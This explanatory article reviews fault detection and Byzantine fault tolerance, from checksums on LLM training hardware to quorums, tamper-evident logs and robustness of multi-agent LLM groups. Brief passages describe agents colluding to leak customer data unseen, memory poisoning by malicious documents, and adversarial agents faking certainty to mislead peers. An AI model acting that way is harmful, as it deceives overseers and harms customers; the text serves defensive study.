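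Freivalds' test, which Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s, checks whether a finished matrix C equals the product AB, without changing how the chip computes C. The checker picks a random vector r of 0s and 1s and tests whether A(Br) = Cr. For n × n matrices, each of the three matrix-vector products takes n² multiplications, so the test takes 3n², compared with n³ for computing AB again.

The wrong product from above, C = (19 22; 47 50), can be tested with four possible choices of r. For r = (1, 0), Br is (5, 7) and A(Br) is (19, 43), but Cr is (19, 47), so the test finds the error. The test also finds the error for r = (1, 1). For r = (0, 1), the wrong number is multiplied by zero, so the two sides agree, and for r = (0, 0) they always agree. The test therefore catches this error half the time.

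The test detects any wrong product at least half the time. Let D be the difference between C and the true product, and suppose D has a nonzero entry d in column j. In that entry's row, Dr equals d × rⱼ plus a sum that does not depend on rⱼ. At most one of the two values of rⱼ can make this total zero, so at least half of all vectors reveal the error. Each repetition with a new random vector at least halves the chance of a miss. After 20 trials, that chance is less than one in a million, and for n = 4,096 the trials take about 1.5 per cent of the computation needed for a second multiplication.

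Both methods assume exact arithmetic, which language-model training does not use. Much of it runs in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two to three significant digits. Near 1,000, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 4, so rounding makes the two sides of a check differ slightly even on a healthy chip. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) tried checksummed multiplication on machines with real silent faults and found that it did not reliably detect them. Altenbernd and colleagues suspect that the faults were outside the circuits that multiply matrices.

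Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, attribute similar failures to rounding. Their system, AEGIS, avoids the problem by computing the checksum before the rounding, which is possible because modern chips add up the products in a 32-bit format and round to 16 bits only at the end. In a test with artificial errors, this checksum caught nearly every error as large as its own typical rounding difference. A checksum of the rounded output did as well only when the errors were about 10,000 times larger. At ByteDance, which runs AEGIS, checksums of rounded outputs did not locate any faulty chips in practice.

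Functions other than multiplication are harder to protect, because most have no simple relation between the sum of the inputs and the sum of the outputs. Lei and colleagues found such a relation for attention, the part of a language model that sets how much each word draws on every other word. Because the attention weights for each word add up to 1, the column sums of one incoming matrix must equal those of one outgoing matrix during the backward pass, the stage of a training step that computes gradients. Comparing these sums takes very little computation, and an error in any of several preceding steps will also make them differ.

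### Comparing neighbours

Neighbouring sensors or robots often observe nearly the same thing, so each one's output can be checked against its neighbours' even though there is no formula it must satisfy. *Distributed Bayesian Algorithms for Fault-Tolerant Event Region Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks* (Krishnamachari and Iyengar, 2004) studies sensors that each report whether they detect an event, such as a chemical leak. Under the paper's simplest rule, a sensor keeps its reading if at least half of its neighbours report the same reading and reverses it otherwise.

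Suppose 1,000 sensors stand in a grid, each with four neighbours, and one in ten is wrong at random. A wrong sensor corrects itself if at most one neighbour is also wrong, which has a probability of 0.9⁴ + 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.95, so about five of the 100 wrong readings remain. About three of the 900 healthy sensors have at least three wrong neighbours and wrongly change their readings. Errors fall from 100 to about nine. This agrees with the published analysis and simulations, in which the method corrected 85 to 95 per cent of faults when up to a tenth of the sensors were faulty. The method does worst at the edge of a leak, where a healthy sensor may be right to disagree with most of its neighbours.

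Robots in a swarm can compare behaviour in the same way. In *Generic, Scalable and Decentralized Fault Detection for Robot Swarms* (2017), Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis have each robot watch its neighbours and learn which kinds of behaviour are common. The robots then vote on whether a neighbour that behaves unusually is faulty. Nobody has to define normal behaviour in advance, so the method still works when the whole swarm switches tasks. In detailed simulations it detected faults quickly and raised few false alarms. Because it looks for rare behaviour, it can miss a fault that resembles what the other robots are doing, such as broken motors in a swarm that has stopped to gather in one place.

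### How local checks can establish a global property

Components can check some properties of the whole system locally if they store the right extra information. A common example is a spanning tree, which links all the components of a network without loops, so that messages can travel up to a single root. Each component stores only which neighbour is its parent. If three components B, C and D point to each other in a circle, each has a parent, so none of them can detect the error from what it stores.

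To fix this, each component also stores two labels, the root's name and its own distance from the root. It checks that all its neighbours store the same root name as it does and that its distance is one more than its parent's. A component with distance 0 must have no parent and must itself be the root it names.

If every component passes, the tree is correct. In the earlier example of the circle, C is the parent of B, D is the parent of C, and B is the parent of D. For all three to pass, B's distance would have to be one more than C's, C's one more than D's, and D's one more than B's. B's distance would then be three more than itself, so at least one of the three must detect a mismatch. If the network has split into two trees with different roots, two neighbours somewhere store different root names. If the named root does not exist, following the parents upwards leads to a component with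 distance 0 and the wrong name.

The labels are short. In a network of 10,000 components, 14 bits are enough for a name and another 14 for a distance. Korman, Kutten and Peleg studied which properties allow such checks and call these arrangements proof labelling schemes. The check shows that an error exists, but the component that detects it may not be the one at fault.

### Recovering from any state

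Some systems correct themselves without detecting the error. A system is self-stabilising if it reaches correct operation from any starting state, including one scrambled by a fault. Edsger Dijkstra introduced the idea in 1974 with a ring of machines that pass around a token. Only the machine holding the token may do a restricted task, such as writing to a shared disk.

In a ring of four machines, labeled 0 to 3, each machine stores a number from 0 to 3 and can read the number stored by the machine before it. Machine 0 holds the token when its number equals machine 3's, and it passes the token on by adding 1 to its own number, or resetting it to 0 if it was 3. Every other machine holds the token when its number differs from that of the machine before it, and passes the token on by copying that machine's number.

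In normal operation exactly one machine holds the token. Suppose a fault leaves the numbers 2, 0, 3 and 2, so that all four machines think they hold it. They may move in any order, for example this one:

| Step | Machine 0 | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 | Token held by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the fault | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0, 1, 2 and 3 |
| Machine 3 copies | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 and 2 |
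| Machine 1 copies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Machine 2 copies | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Machine 3 copies | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Machine 0 adds 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

After two moves a single token is left, and from then on it circulates normally.

This happens from every starting state. A move never increases the number of tokens, because the machine that moves loses its own token and passes at most one to its successor. At least one token always exists, because if machines 1 to 3 all match their predecessors, then machine 3 matches machine 0, which gives machine 0 a token. Machines 1 to 3 can hold at most three of the four possible numbers, so as machine 0 keeps adding 1, it eventually reaches a number that no other machine has. It cannot move again until that number has travelled all the way round, and by then all the numbers are equal and only machine 0 holds a token.

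Until the ring recovers, several machines may write to the disk at once, and no machine can detect this. The ring recovers only if the faults pause for long enough and every machine follows its rule. A single machine that never copies its predecessor's number stops the token permanently.

### What silent faults do to a language model

Later steps in a training run can also undo some of the effect of a bad step. To find out how much, Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent faults. They paired each with a healthy machine and ran the same training on both. They made the software perform every operation in a fixed order, so any difference between the two had to come from the hardware.

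On the worst machine, almost 3 per cent of the values from one stage of attention were wrong, while several others had fewer than one wrong value in 100 million. To measure the effect on single steps, Ma and colleagues copied the healthy machine's parameters to the faulty one after every step. The error in the gradient was then at most 5.1 per cent of the gradient's overall size.

Without this copying, the parameters drifted further and further from the correct ones. Yet the loss, the measure of prediction error that engineers normally watch during training, looked the same as on the healthy machine. The parameters drifted about equally fast on most of the machines, regardless of how often the machines made errors. Ma and colleagues conclude that the faults only push training onto a different path, after which the parameters diverge largely on their own.

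Errors that change the course of training do not necessarily make the model worse. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model (trained it further for a particular task), most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. Their answers differed no more than they would have after reshuffling the training data. But on one faulty machine, the loss jumped shortly before the end of training on a reading-comprehension task, and the resulting model scored zero, compared with 91 per cent for the healthy machine's model. On two other machines, similar jumps came earlier and training recovered. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, an article in IEEE Micro that also used real faulty hardware, found that the damage depends strongly on how stable the training is.

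These experiments were small, with one machine per model, and Ma and colleagues saw no jumps in loss when training from scratch. A check that slows a chip down can also hide the fault it is meant to find. One machine made errors at every step under light monitoring but only rarely when the experimenters compared every intermediate value, probably because the comparisons left its chips less busy. Zheng and colleagues also found that error rates on two of ByteDance's defective GPUs fell under detailed monitoring.

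### Recomputing a suspicious step

Since the loss is a poor guide, Altenbernd and colleagues watch the size of the parameter updates instead. Their detector measures how much each step changes the most affected group of parameters, and learns early in training how much this figure usually varies between steps. Let μ be the usual variation and ΔG the rise in the gradient's overall size since the last step. The detector raises an alarm if the figure jumps by more than

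μ ÷ (0.05 × √ΔG).

To raise an alarm, the jump has to be 20 times the usual variation if ΔG is 1, but only twice if ΔG is 100. After an alarm, the system computes the step again from the same data, because an unusual batch will produce the same jump again but a passing fault probably won't.

They tested this by injecting faults about once every 100 steps into models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. In the largest model, the faults raised the final loss from 3.26 to 3.34, and recomputation brought it back to 3.26. Without the detector, each fault set training back by the equivalent of 30 to 40 steps. The detector slowed training by only about 1 per cent. The test was favourable because it ran on a single GPU and they switched off the faults during recomputation.

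Xia, Xu and colleagues (*TrainSDC*, 2026) argue that the size of a disturbance can be a misleading guide to its lasting damage. They injected faults into different parts of two small models and compared the largest change in loss with the change that remained at the end. Errors in most parts of the forward pass, where the model makes its predictions, caused large jumps in loss that soon faded. Errors in the queries and keys, the numbers from which attention computes its weights, hardly showed at first but did the most lasting damage.

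TrainSDC therefore computes the queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results. For the rest of the forward pass, it measures how much the signal grows in selected layers on each worker (here, one GPU) and compares this with the median of the other workers. If either check raises an alarm, the system repeats the step.

In the backward pass, TrainSDC reduces the harm from errors instead of detecting them. Computers store a number as a fraction and an exponent. Flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 makes the number larger, and flipping it from 1 to 0 makes it smaller. Gradients are usually tiny, so many of their exponent bits are 0. For example, a gradient of 2⁻²⁰ has a 0 in the bit worth 16, and a flip there multiplies it by 65,536. TrainSDC multiplies all gradients by 2¹⁵ during the calculation and divides them by it afterwards. The same bit is then a 1 during the calculation,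 so a flip divides the gradient by 65,536. This effectively loses one gradient, which does much less harm than a gradient so large that it drowns out all the others.

In tests on six GPUs, the heaviest faults made unprotected training break down completely, while the protected runs ended within 0.001 of the normal loss. The method slowed one model by 1.65 per cent and the other by 6.76 per cent. It detected all errors in the queries and keys, but only 71 and 63 per cent of the injected forward-pass faults overall, so the good final results depended partly on missed errors fading without correction. As in the other study, the experimenters switched off the faults for repeated steps.

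Xia and colleagues also tested the detector of Altenbernd and colleagues. It kept training running under heavy faults but removed only about 40 per cent of the lasting damage from light ones. It also slowed training by 11 to 12 per cent, far more than the 1 per cent its designers measured. Part of the gap may come from the smaller batches in the later test, since a check that takes a fixed time per step takes up a larger share of a short step. Xia and colleagues also had little reason to tune a detector they were comparing with their own method, so the true slowdown probably lies between the two measurements.

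### Checks in production

AEGIS has had a long test on real errors, whereas injected faults can only show that a method works on the errors its designers had in mind. AEGIS uses the matrix and attention checksums described above, and also checks calculations that training already does twice. Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and computes them again later. AEGIS stores a fingerprint of the first result and compares it with the second. This caught a GPU whose memory had flipped a bit without setting off an alarm in its error-correcting code. Unlike a fingerprint mismatch, a checksum mismatch may be due to rounding, so AEGIS repeats the suspicious part of the calculation, usually while the chip is waiting for others.

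In 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, AEGIS found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs and slowed training by 0.86 per cent. That rate is equivalent to one incident every eight days in a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure, so without AEGIS, engineers running such a cluster would have noticed one about every seven weeks. Incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the period to five in the second, which is consistent with removing the faulty GPUs having helped. Lei and colleagues also tested AEGIS on eight machines known to be faulty, with ten training runs on each. It identified all eight, while the manufacturer's tests, which take hours, found two. Other methods found only one faulty GPU that AEGIS had missed, but all the methods may have missed others.

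When something goes visibly wrong, engineers need to find the responsible chip. SDCHunter, the system of Zheng and colleagues, gives two replicas identical data and compares fingerprints where one group of layers passes its results to the next. This narrows the search to a small group of GPUs, which can be removed from the job while a finer comparison continues elsewhere. Comparing after every operation would make training almost eight times slower. SDCHunter has handled 40 incidents, and finding the defective GPU now takes less than an hour instead of days. The method requires healthy chips to produce results that agree to the last bit, so ByteDance fixes the order of all additions, which barely slows training.

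### What the checks take for granted

All these methods assume an honest checker. A component that makes up a number can attach a valid checksum to it, and in AEGIS the GPU that does the work also computes the fingerprints. Freivalds' test is more robust because the checker can do its own small calculation. AEGIS's matrix checksum is the same test with a fixed vector of ones, which is good enough for random faults. But errors of +4 and −4 in the same row, for example, cancel out, so anyone who knows the vector could construct a wrong product that passes. To catch a dishonest component, the checker has to choose the vector at random after receiving the product.

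The methods also assume that errors are independent. Recomputing a step on the same chip exposes only faults that come and go. Some of the defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied got a repeated calculation wrong every time, and if the wrong result is the same each time, comparing the runs doesn't reveal the error. Lei and colleagues report that all their incidents were irregular, but this is partly because they detected most of them by comparing two runs on the same GPU. Similarly, if the hundred faulty sensors in the grid are all in one corner because water got in there, most of them have faulty neighbours with matching readings.

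Finally, most neighbours have to work correctly. With six workers, TrainSDC compares each worker with the median of the other five, and that median stays reliable if up to two of the five are faulty. The tree labels can fail with only one bad component. If B has distance 4 in the circle of B, C and D, then D can have 5 and C 6, and both pass their checks. Only B's own check fails, because its distance should be 7. If B does not report this, no other component can detect the error.

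## What changes when a component may lie?

The methods so far work because most components report truthfully about themselves and their neighbours. From here on, a component is called dishonest if it departs from the agreed procedure in any way, whether because of an intruder, a greedy owner or a worn circuit, and honest otherwise.

### Where the earlier methods fail

A heartbeat shows only that some program on a machine is still sending messages on time. An intruder can leave that program running, so the suspicion level φ stays low and every ping gets an answer.

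A component can do more damage by lying about others than by lying about itself. In Lifeguard's tests, overloaded machines caused false alarms by accident, but a dishonest machine could raise them on purpose. Lifeguard's remedy would not stop it, because each machine scores its own reliability. A false alarm can also trigger a repair. ByteDance's recovery system removes a whole pipeline at a time, so one machine that pretended to be stuck could take several healthy ones out of service with it.

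Voting among neighbours has a different weakness, which is that a few dishonest sensors can surround an honest one. Three are enough to outvote it every time, whereas random faults in the grid described earlier seldom gave a healthy sensor enough wrong neighbours to change its reading. The overall share of bad sensors is therefore no longer a good guide to the harm they do. Averages are even easier to distort. If 999 machines report a load of 0.5 and one reports 1,000, the average roughly triples, unless the rule for combining the reports limits the effect of any single one.

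Restarting from a checkpoint also loses much of its value, because a checkpoint saved after an intrusion may contain whatever the intruder changed. Agents have the same problem with their long-term memory, since a restart that preserves the memory also preserves any corruption in it. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, notes that a malicious document can corrupt this memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later.

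### The Byzantine generals problem

Suppose several machines have to decide which checkpoint to restore. If some go back to step 400 and others to step 500, the job cannot continue. Each machine could tell all the others which step it prefers and then pick the most common answer. This works as long as every honest machine counts the same list of answers. But a dishonest machine can send "400" to one machine and "500" to another, and the honest machines may then pick different steps.

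The difficulty therefore lies in getting one component's value to all the others. Lamport and colleagues describe it as a commander who sends an order to his lieutenants, any of whom, including the commander, may be a traitor. A solution has to meet two conditions:

1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

To settle on a checkpoint, each machine takes a turn as commander and sends its preference to the others. All honest machines then hold identical lists of preferences, so applying any fixed rule to the list gives them the same answer.

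In the basic version, messages arrive unaltered, and the receiver knows who sent each one and can tell when one is missing. A traitor can still send any message, including a false account of what someone else said.

### Why three are not enough

Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980) that three computers are not enough to tolerate one faulty one, though engineers had generally assumed they were. The proof compares situations that look the same to one of the computers.

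Suppose first that the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1, "The commander said retreat." The second condition requires Lieutenant 1 to attack.

Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He tells Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 is loyal and tells Lieutenant 1, "The commander said retreat." Lieutenant 1 has received the same messages as before, so he must again attack.

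The commander told Lieutenant 2 to retreat, but Lieutenant 1 reports that the order was to attack. Lieutenant 2 likewise can't rule out that the commander is loyal and the other lieutenant is lying, so he must retreat. Lieutenant 1 attacks, so the two loyal lieutenants act differently, which breaks the first condition. Further rounds of messages don't help, because the traitor can keep telling each lieutenant a consistent story.

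Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, because they have seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. This result does have a rigorous proof.

The result extends to larger groups. Suppose a method let six generals tolerate two traitors. Three computers could then use it by each simulating two generals. One faulty computer would corrupt only two of the six generals, so the three computers would tolerate one fault, which is impossible. The same reasoning rules out any method for 3f generals with f traitors, so tolerating f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals.

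Requiring only rough agreement does not lower this number. Suppose the lieutenants had to attack within ten minutes of each other. The commander could use one o'clock to mean "attack" and two o'clock to mean "retreat". With one extra exchange between the lieutenants, a method for agreeing roughly on the time would also let them agree exactly on whether to attack or retreat.

### How four can agree

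With four generals, one of them a traitor, one extra round of messages is enough for the loyal generals to agree. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he received, and each then follows the majority of the three orders he has.

If a lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant receives the true order twice, once from the commander and once from the other loyal lieutenant, and at most one false version, so the majority is correct. If the commander is the traitor, he may send three different orders, but the lieutenants are all loyal and pass them on faithfully. All three then have the same three orders, so they make the same choice. If no order has a majority, they retreat by default.

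To handle more traitors, the lieutenants repeat the procedure inside each round, each acting as commander for the value he received. The number of messages per order grows quickly, from 9 with four generals and one traitor to 156 with seven generals and two traitors and 3,609 with ten generals and three traitors.

### Quorum arithmetic

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) presented a method meant to be fast enough for everyday use. It keeps complete copies of a service, called replicas, on different machines and does not need predictable network delays. Such methods rely on quorums, which are sets of components large enough that any two quorums share an honest member.

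Let there be 3f + 1 components, of which at most f are dishonest. Dishonest components may never answer, so the others cannot safely wait for more than 2f + 1 replies. Take this number as the quorum size. Two quorums together have 2 × (2f + 1) = 4f + 2 places, but there are only 3f + 1 components to fill them, so they share at least

(4f + 2) − (3f + 1) = f + 1

components. Since at most f are dishonest, at least one of the shared components is honest.

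| Dishonest components tolerated | Components needed | Quorum size | Least overlap of two quorums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| 33 | 100 | 67 | 34 |

The components can now treat a decision as final once a quorum has voted for it. Two conflicting decisions would each need a quorum, and the honest component shared by both quorums would have had to vote for both decisions, which the procedure forbids. With only 3f components, a quorum could contain no more than 2f, and two quorums might share only f components, all of them dishonest.

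The overlap keeps decisions consistent however slow the network is, but it does not guarantee that a decision is ever reached. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, by Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, explains why for crash faults, and the same reason applies when components may lie.

The count also assumes that many replicas do not become faulty at once. If they all run the same program, one bug can push the number of faulty replicas past the limit. Writing several versions of the program helps only partly, because programmers tend to make similar mistakes in similar places, as the blog post *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020) points out in discussing Castro and Liskov's method.

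### What signatures change

A digital signature is a short value that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can check. If the commander signs each order, a lieutenant can no longer invent an order from the commander.

With signatures that cannot be forged, three generals can cope with one traitor. A traitorous commander may sign "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other, but the lieutenants exchange their signed orders. Both then hold two conflicting orders that only the commander could have signed, so they know he is the traitor and follow the same default. Lamport and colleagues show that a longer version of this exchange works for any number of generals and traitors.

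This result covers a single order. If the components then take a majority vote on their own values, the honest ones must also be in the majority, so tolerating f dishonest components requires at least 2f + 1 in total. Pease and colleagues state that 2f + 1 is enough when components sign their messages.

Signatures reduce the number of components needed only if the components can know when all messages have arrived. Suppose machines X, Y and Z vote on a checkpoint over a network with unpredictable delays, and one of them may be dishonest and stay silent. Each decision must then rely on two votes, because the third may never arrive. If Z is dishonest, it can sign a vote for step 400 with X and another for step 500 with Y, and both machines may act before they see each other's votes. The two signatures would prove that Z cheated, but only after X and Y had acted on different checkpoints. On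 such networks, quorum methods therefore need 3f + 1 components to tolerate f dishonest ones, even with signatures.

Signatures and quorums do not make a value correct. If a faulty radar reports a missile that does not exist, a Byzantine agreement method only ensures that every honest computer uses the same false report. Lamport and colleagues recommend using several separate radars for important readings. Similarly, if an agent signs a statement that it has checked a client's identity, the signature proves who made the statement but not that the check happened.

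### Proving misbehaviour afterwards

Masking a dishonest component takes a lot of resources because several replicas do the same work all the time. Another option is to let each component work alone but keep evidence of what it did. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) describe such a system in *PeerReview* and call the property accountability.

One of their examples is a server with ten units of storage to lend. It lends five to client A, then lends eight to client C before A has returned them. Each client sees a valid answer, so the only way to detect that the server has promised 13 units is to compare the two answers.

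PeerReview makes each component keep a log of all the messages it sends and receives. The log is tamper-evident, meaning that others can notice later changes. It uses a hash function H, which turns any data into a short value in such a way that nobody can feasibly find other data with the same value. The hash of each entry includes the hash before it:

hash of entry k = H(hash of entry k − 1, entry k).

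Changing one log entry changes the hashes of all later entries. Each message carries the sender's latest hash and signature, and the receiver sends back a signed hash of its own. If a component later rewrites its log, its hashes will no longer match the ones that others hold.

The server could try to keep two logs, one to show A and one to show C. To prevent this, A and C forward the signed hashes to the server's witnesses, which are other components that check it. The witnesses ask the server for one continuous log that contains all these hashes, and a server with two separate logs cannot produce it.

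The witnesses then replay the log. They start a correct copy of the server's software from a saved state, feed it the recorded messages and compare its answers with the recorded ones. In the example, the correct copy does not lend C eight units, but the log shows that the server did. This mismatch and the server's signature together prove that the server is faulty, and any other component can check the proof for itself.

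If a component does not hand over its log, that does not prove it is faulty, because the network may simply be slow. The witnesses mark it as suspected, and the others can stop dealing with it until it answers. An honest component can always clear itself, and PeerReview never produces proof against one. *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* (2006) discusses disputes in which two components accuse each other of having failed, and this procedure settles such disputes too.

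In one experiment, three computers in an email system pretended that a stored message did not exist. PeerReview exposed them after their first false answer, and the system restored the message from backup copies.

### How many witnesses, and at what cost

Masking needs more than two thirds of the components to be honest, while PeerReview needs only one honest witness for each dishonest component. If 1,000 out of 10,000 components may be dishonest, guaranteeing an honest witness takes 1,000 witnesses per component. But if each component has seven witnesses picked at random, the chance that all seven are dishonest is about 0.1⁷, or one in ten million, so the chance that any of the 10,000 components has only dishonest witnesses is about one in a thousand. For a million components with the same share of dishonest ones, nine witnesses each keep that chance at about one in a thousand.

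Witnesses repeat the work of the components they check. When each file server had two other servers as witnesses, the servers could handle only about a third as many requests, although they recovered nearly all of their speed during short bursts by postponing the checks. In the email system, five witnesses per computer raised network traffic from 18 to about 80 kilobits per second. A selfish component might prefer to skip this work, and *FullReview* (Diarra, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2014) proposes a version for groups with selfish members.

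### What nobody can prove

PeerReview can expose only faults that affect a message to an honest component, directly or through a chain of other messages. Suppose a client asks the server for more storage than the rules allow and the server grants it. If neither reveals this, an honest client has no evidence against either. Haeberlen and colleagues consider such faults unimportant in practice, because the honest components see only correct behaviour. That is reasonable for lending storage but less so for AI agents. If two of a bank's agents secretly pass a customer's data to an outsider, the bank's other components may never receive a wrong message, but the customer is still harmed.

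False readings from the outside world are hard to expose too. A weather station that reports a breeze as a gale has still followed its program, and only other stations or a satellite image could show the mistake. Actions that follow the wording of the rules but not their intention also escape detection. If the rules let members choose how much storage to contribute, nobody can expose a member who contributes none.

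The evidence also arrives after the fact. Haeberlen and colleagues accept that evidence after the fact is not enough if a fault does irreversible damage, such as making a cash machine pay out money. Accountability works best where someone can still undo the harm, or where the threat of exposure deters it.

### Recovery on a schedule

Witnesses cannot detect an intruder who does nothing unusual, so the intruder can wait until they control enough components. *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* (Castro and Liskov, 2000) addresses this by restoring every replica at regular intervals, whether or not anyone suspects that replica.

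Suppose an intruder takes over one more of 100 replicas each day. Without recovery, 34 are compromised after 34 days, one more than quorums can tolerate. If each replica returns to a clean state once a week, only about seven are compromised at any time. The system can survive any number of intrusions over its lifetime, as long as fewer than a third of the replicas become faulty within one "window of vulnerability". The length of this window depends mainly on how often replicas recover. In experiments, even a short window had little effect on the speed of the service, though an attack that floods the system with traffic may lengthen the window.

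Scheduled recovery needs a clean copy that the intruder cannot reach. It also helps much less if the intruder can immediately get back in through the same flaw. If an AI model is misaligned, the fault may be in its parameters, in which case restarting from the original copy restores the fault every time.

### One party posing as many

All these limits are numbers of components, so they hold only if one party cannot pass for many. Suppose 100 honest phones take part in a vote. Quorums can tolerate up to 49 dishonest phones, because the total of 149 is more than three times 49. Anyone who can register 50 invented phones can break the guarantee. Computer scientists call this use of invented identities a Sybil attack.

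The system has to make identities scarce, for example with certificates that tie each signing key to one known machine. If a component can invent members, more voting does not help, because the invented members vote too. PeerReview also does not let components choose their own identifiers, because in some versions the identifier determines a component's witnesses. The system must stop a component caught misbehaving from returning under a new name. Free Haven's *The Difficulty of Accountability* points out that a fixed list of known members makes a bad reputation permanent, and that contracts can discipline operators whose names are known.

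A company that owns its accelerators can easily keep such a list. Keeping one is harder for phones, and for agents the list may not show how many can fail independently. An operator can give 1,000 agents separate certificates, but if they all run the same model, they may still fail together. A cautious operator should then perhaps count them as one component in the quorum calculation, not 1,000.

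### Replaying and comparing language models

Byzantine methods usually assume that honest components produce the same output from the same input. Both a witness replaying a log and a vote based on matching results depend on this. Since a language model's output is usually partly random, two honest agents can give different answers to the same question.

Ordinary programs also use random numbers, and PeerReview handles them by recording the seed, the starting value from which a program generates them. An operator that runs a model on its own hardware could also record the seed and fix the order of calculations, as ByteDance does to compare its training replicas. A customer that uses a model through another company's service usually has no such control.

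Another solution is to record the model's text as an external input and replay only the ordinary software around it. This software checks permissions, calls tools and updates records, and it can be made repeatable. A witness could then prove that the software let an agent open a file without permission, but not that the agent's reason for opening it was bad. Quorums can also protect a list of permissions or the order of payments, because these are plain data.

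When components produce text, a vote can compare short final answers, such as a number or a yes or no. Even then, random variation uses up some of the tolerance for dishonesty. Suppose seven honest components each give the usual answer 70 per cent of the time, independently. A group of seven can tolerate two faults, but more than two of these components will depart from the usual answer in about 35 per cent of cases.

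### Can one honest agent withstand six?

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups of seven language-model agents still perform well when six are malicious, and presents this as exceeding the classical limit of one third on malicious members.

The honest agent in the first experiment was GPT-4o mini, and the six "malicious" agents were the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo with the same ordinary instructions. The agents exchanged answers over several rounds. For each task, the experimenters picked ten questions that strong models tend to get right and weak ones wrong. When all the agents could communicate with each other, the group got nine of ten maths problems right and eight of ten questions about safe behaviour. In a star-shaped network with a weak agent at the centre, it got only one of the ten safety questions right.

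The weak agents were poor substitutes for traitors. In the fully connected maths test, 63 per cent of individual answers were right before any discussion. Even if the strong agent was always right, the six weak agents treated as malicious must have been right more than half the time.

In a second experiment, the group chose the answer with the highest average confidence. When each agent stated its own confidence, the group got only two to four of the ten safety questions right. In the other version, a small classifier estimated from each model's internal activity whether the agent's answer was right. The group then answered all ten questions correctly in every network, although only one agent in seven was right before the discussion. This mainly shows that the classifier could pick out the one correct agent. Using the classifier also requires access to the inside of every model, which an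 operator often lacks for untrusted components.

Ten questions are also very few. A system that is right 75 per cent of the time answers all ten correctly about once in 18 attempts, and the experimenters had chosen these questions to tell the two models apart.

The experiments do not contradict the one-third limit, which applies to guarantees that must hold however the bad members behave. They measure how often a group is right when its bad members fail in one particular way. Lamport and colleagues call the generals problem vacuous when only one general is loyal, because he has no other loyal general to agree with.

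The tasks also differ in whether a participant can find the answer alone, which matters more in practice. A lieutenant cannot check what the commander ordered, so he depends entirely on messages. A capable agent can solve a maths problem itself and ignore the other six agents. It can therefore withstand a dishonest majority on questions it can answer alone, but not when it has to rely on the others for the facts.

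### Who should judge an agent's answer?

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, object that a dishonest agent can claim to be certain. They tested the method based on stated confidence with four strong agents, two weak but honest ones and one adversary that gave a weak model's answers with 100 per cent confidence. On 100 maths problems, the strong agents were individually right about 80 per cent of the time before the discussion. Afterwards, the majority of the honest agents was right on only 38 to 49 per cent of the problems. On a harder mathematics competition, the score fell to zero in every network tested. The adversary could mislead the others without persuading them, because under this method agents follow whichever agent states the highest confidence.

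Their own method has each agent score its neighbours' answers itself. The agent ignores up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own. F is the largest number of bad neighbours the designers expect any agent to have. The agent then revises its answer using the rest. The agents repeat this for six rounds.

Because agents ignore some of their neighbours, the network needs enough connections to avoid splitting into groups that no longer influence each other. Lee and colleagues require that, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with F + 1 or more neighbours outside it. That member still receives an answer from outside its group after ignoring F neighbours. Seven fully connected agents meet this condition for F = 3. A chain fails it even for F = 1, because when it is divided in half, no agent has more than one neighbour in the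 other half.

With this method, the honest majority was right on 78 or 79 per cent of the 100 maths problems and on 77 to 83 per cent of the competition problems. The method also worked in a smaller test with three adversaries among seven agents, again more than a third. As in the earlier study, the agents could work out the answers themselves, so these results do not contradict the classical limit either.

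The method is better at preventing harm than at improving answers. In one test with small open models, discussion raised the accuracy of the strong agents from 68 per cent to about 71. But discussion with three adversaries lowered the accuracy of four copies of the much more capable GPT-5.6 Sol from 100 per cent to 93. Six rounds among seven agents also take 91 language model calls per question.

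Lee and colleagues tested only groups of seven or nine agents and one kind of dishonest behaviour. An adversary that wrote its wrong answers to appeal to the agents scoring them might do much more damage. They prove only that each answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. If the agent is a poor judge, or is too confident in its own mistake, a high score is weak evidence that the answer is right. This risk is modest for maths problems with a checkable answer but serious for the bank's agents, which may have no reliable way to score another agent's decision to turn a client away.

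## How can work be verified when most of it goes unchecked?

An operator that cannot inspect every component can still do spot checks, fully verifying a small, randomly chosen part of the work. How much a spot check reveals about the rest depends on how common faults are and whether the components can predict the checks.

### What a random sample can find

Suppose a share p of the components is bad and a check always recognises a bad one. The chance that n random checks all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one bad component is

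1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

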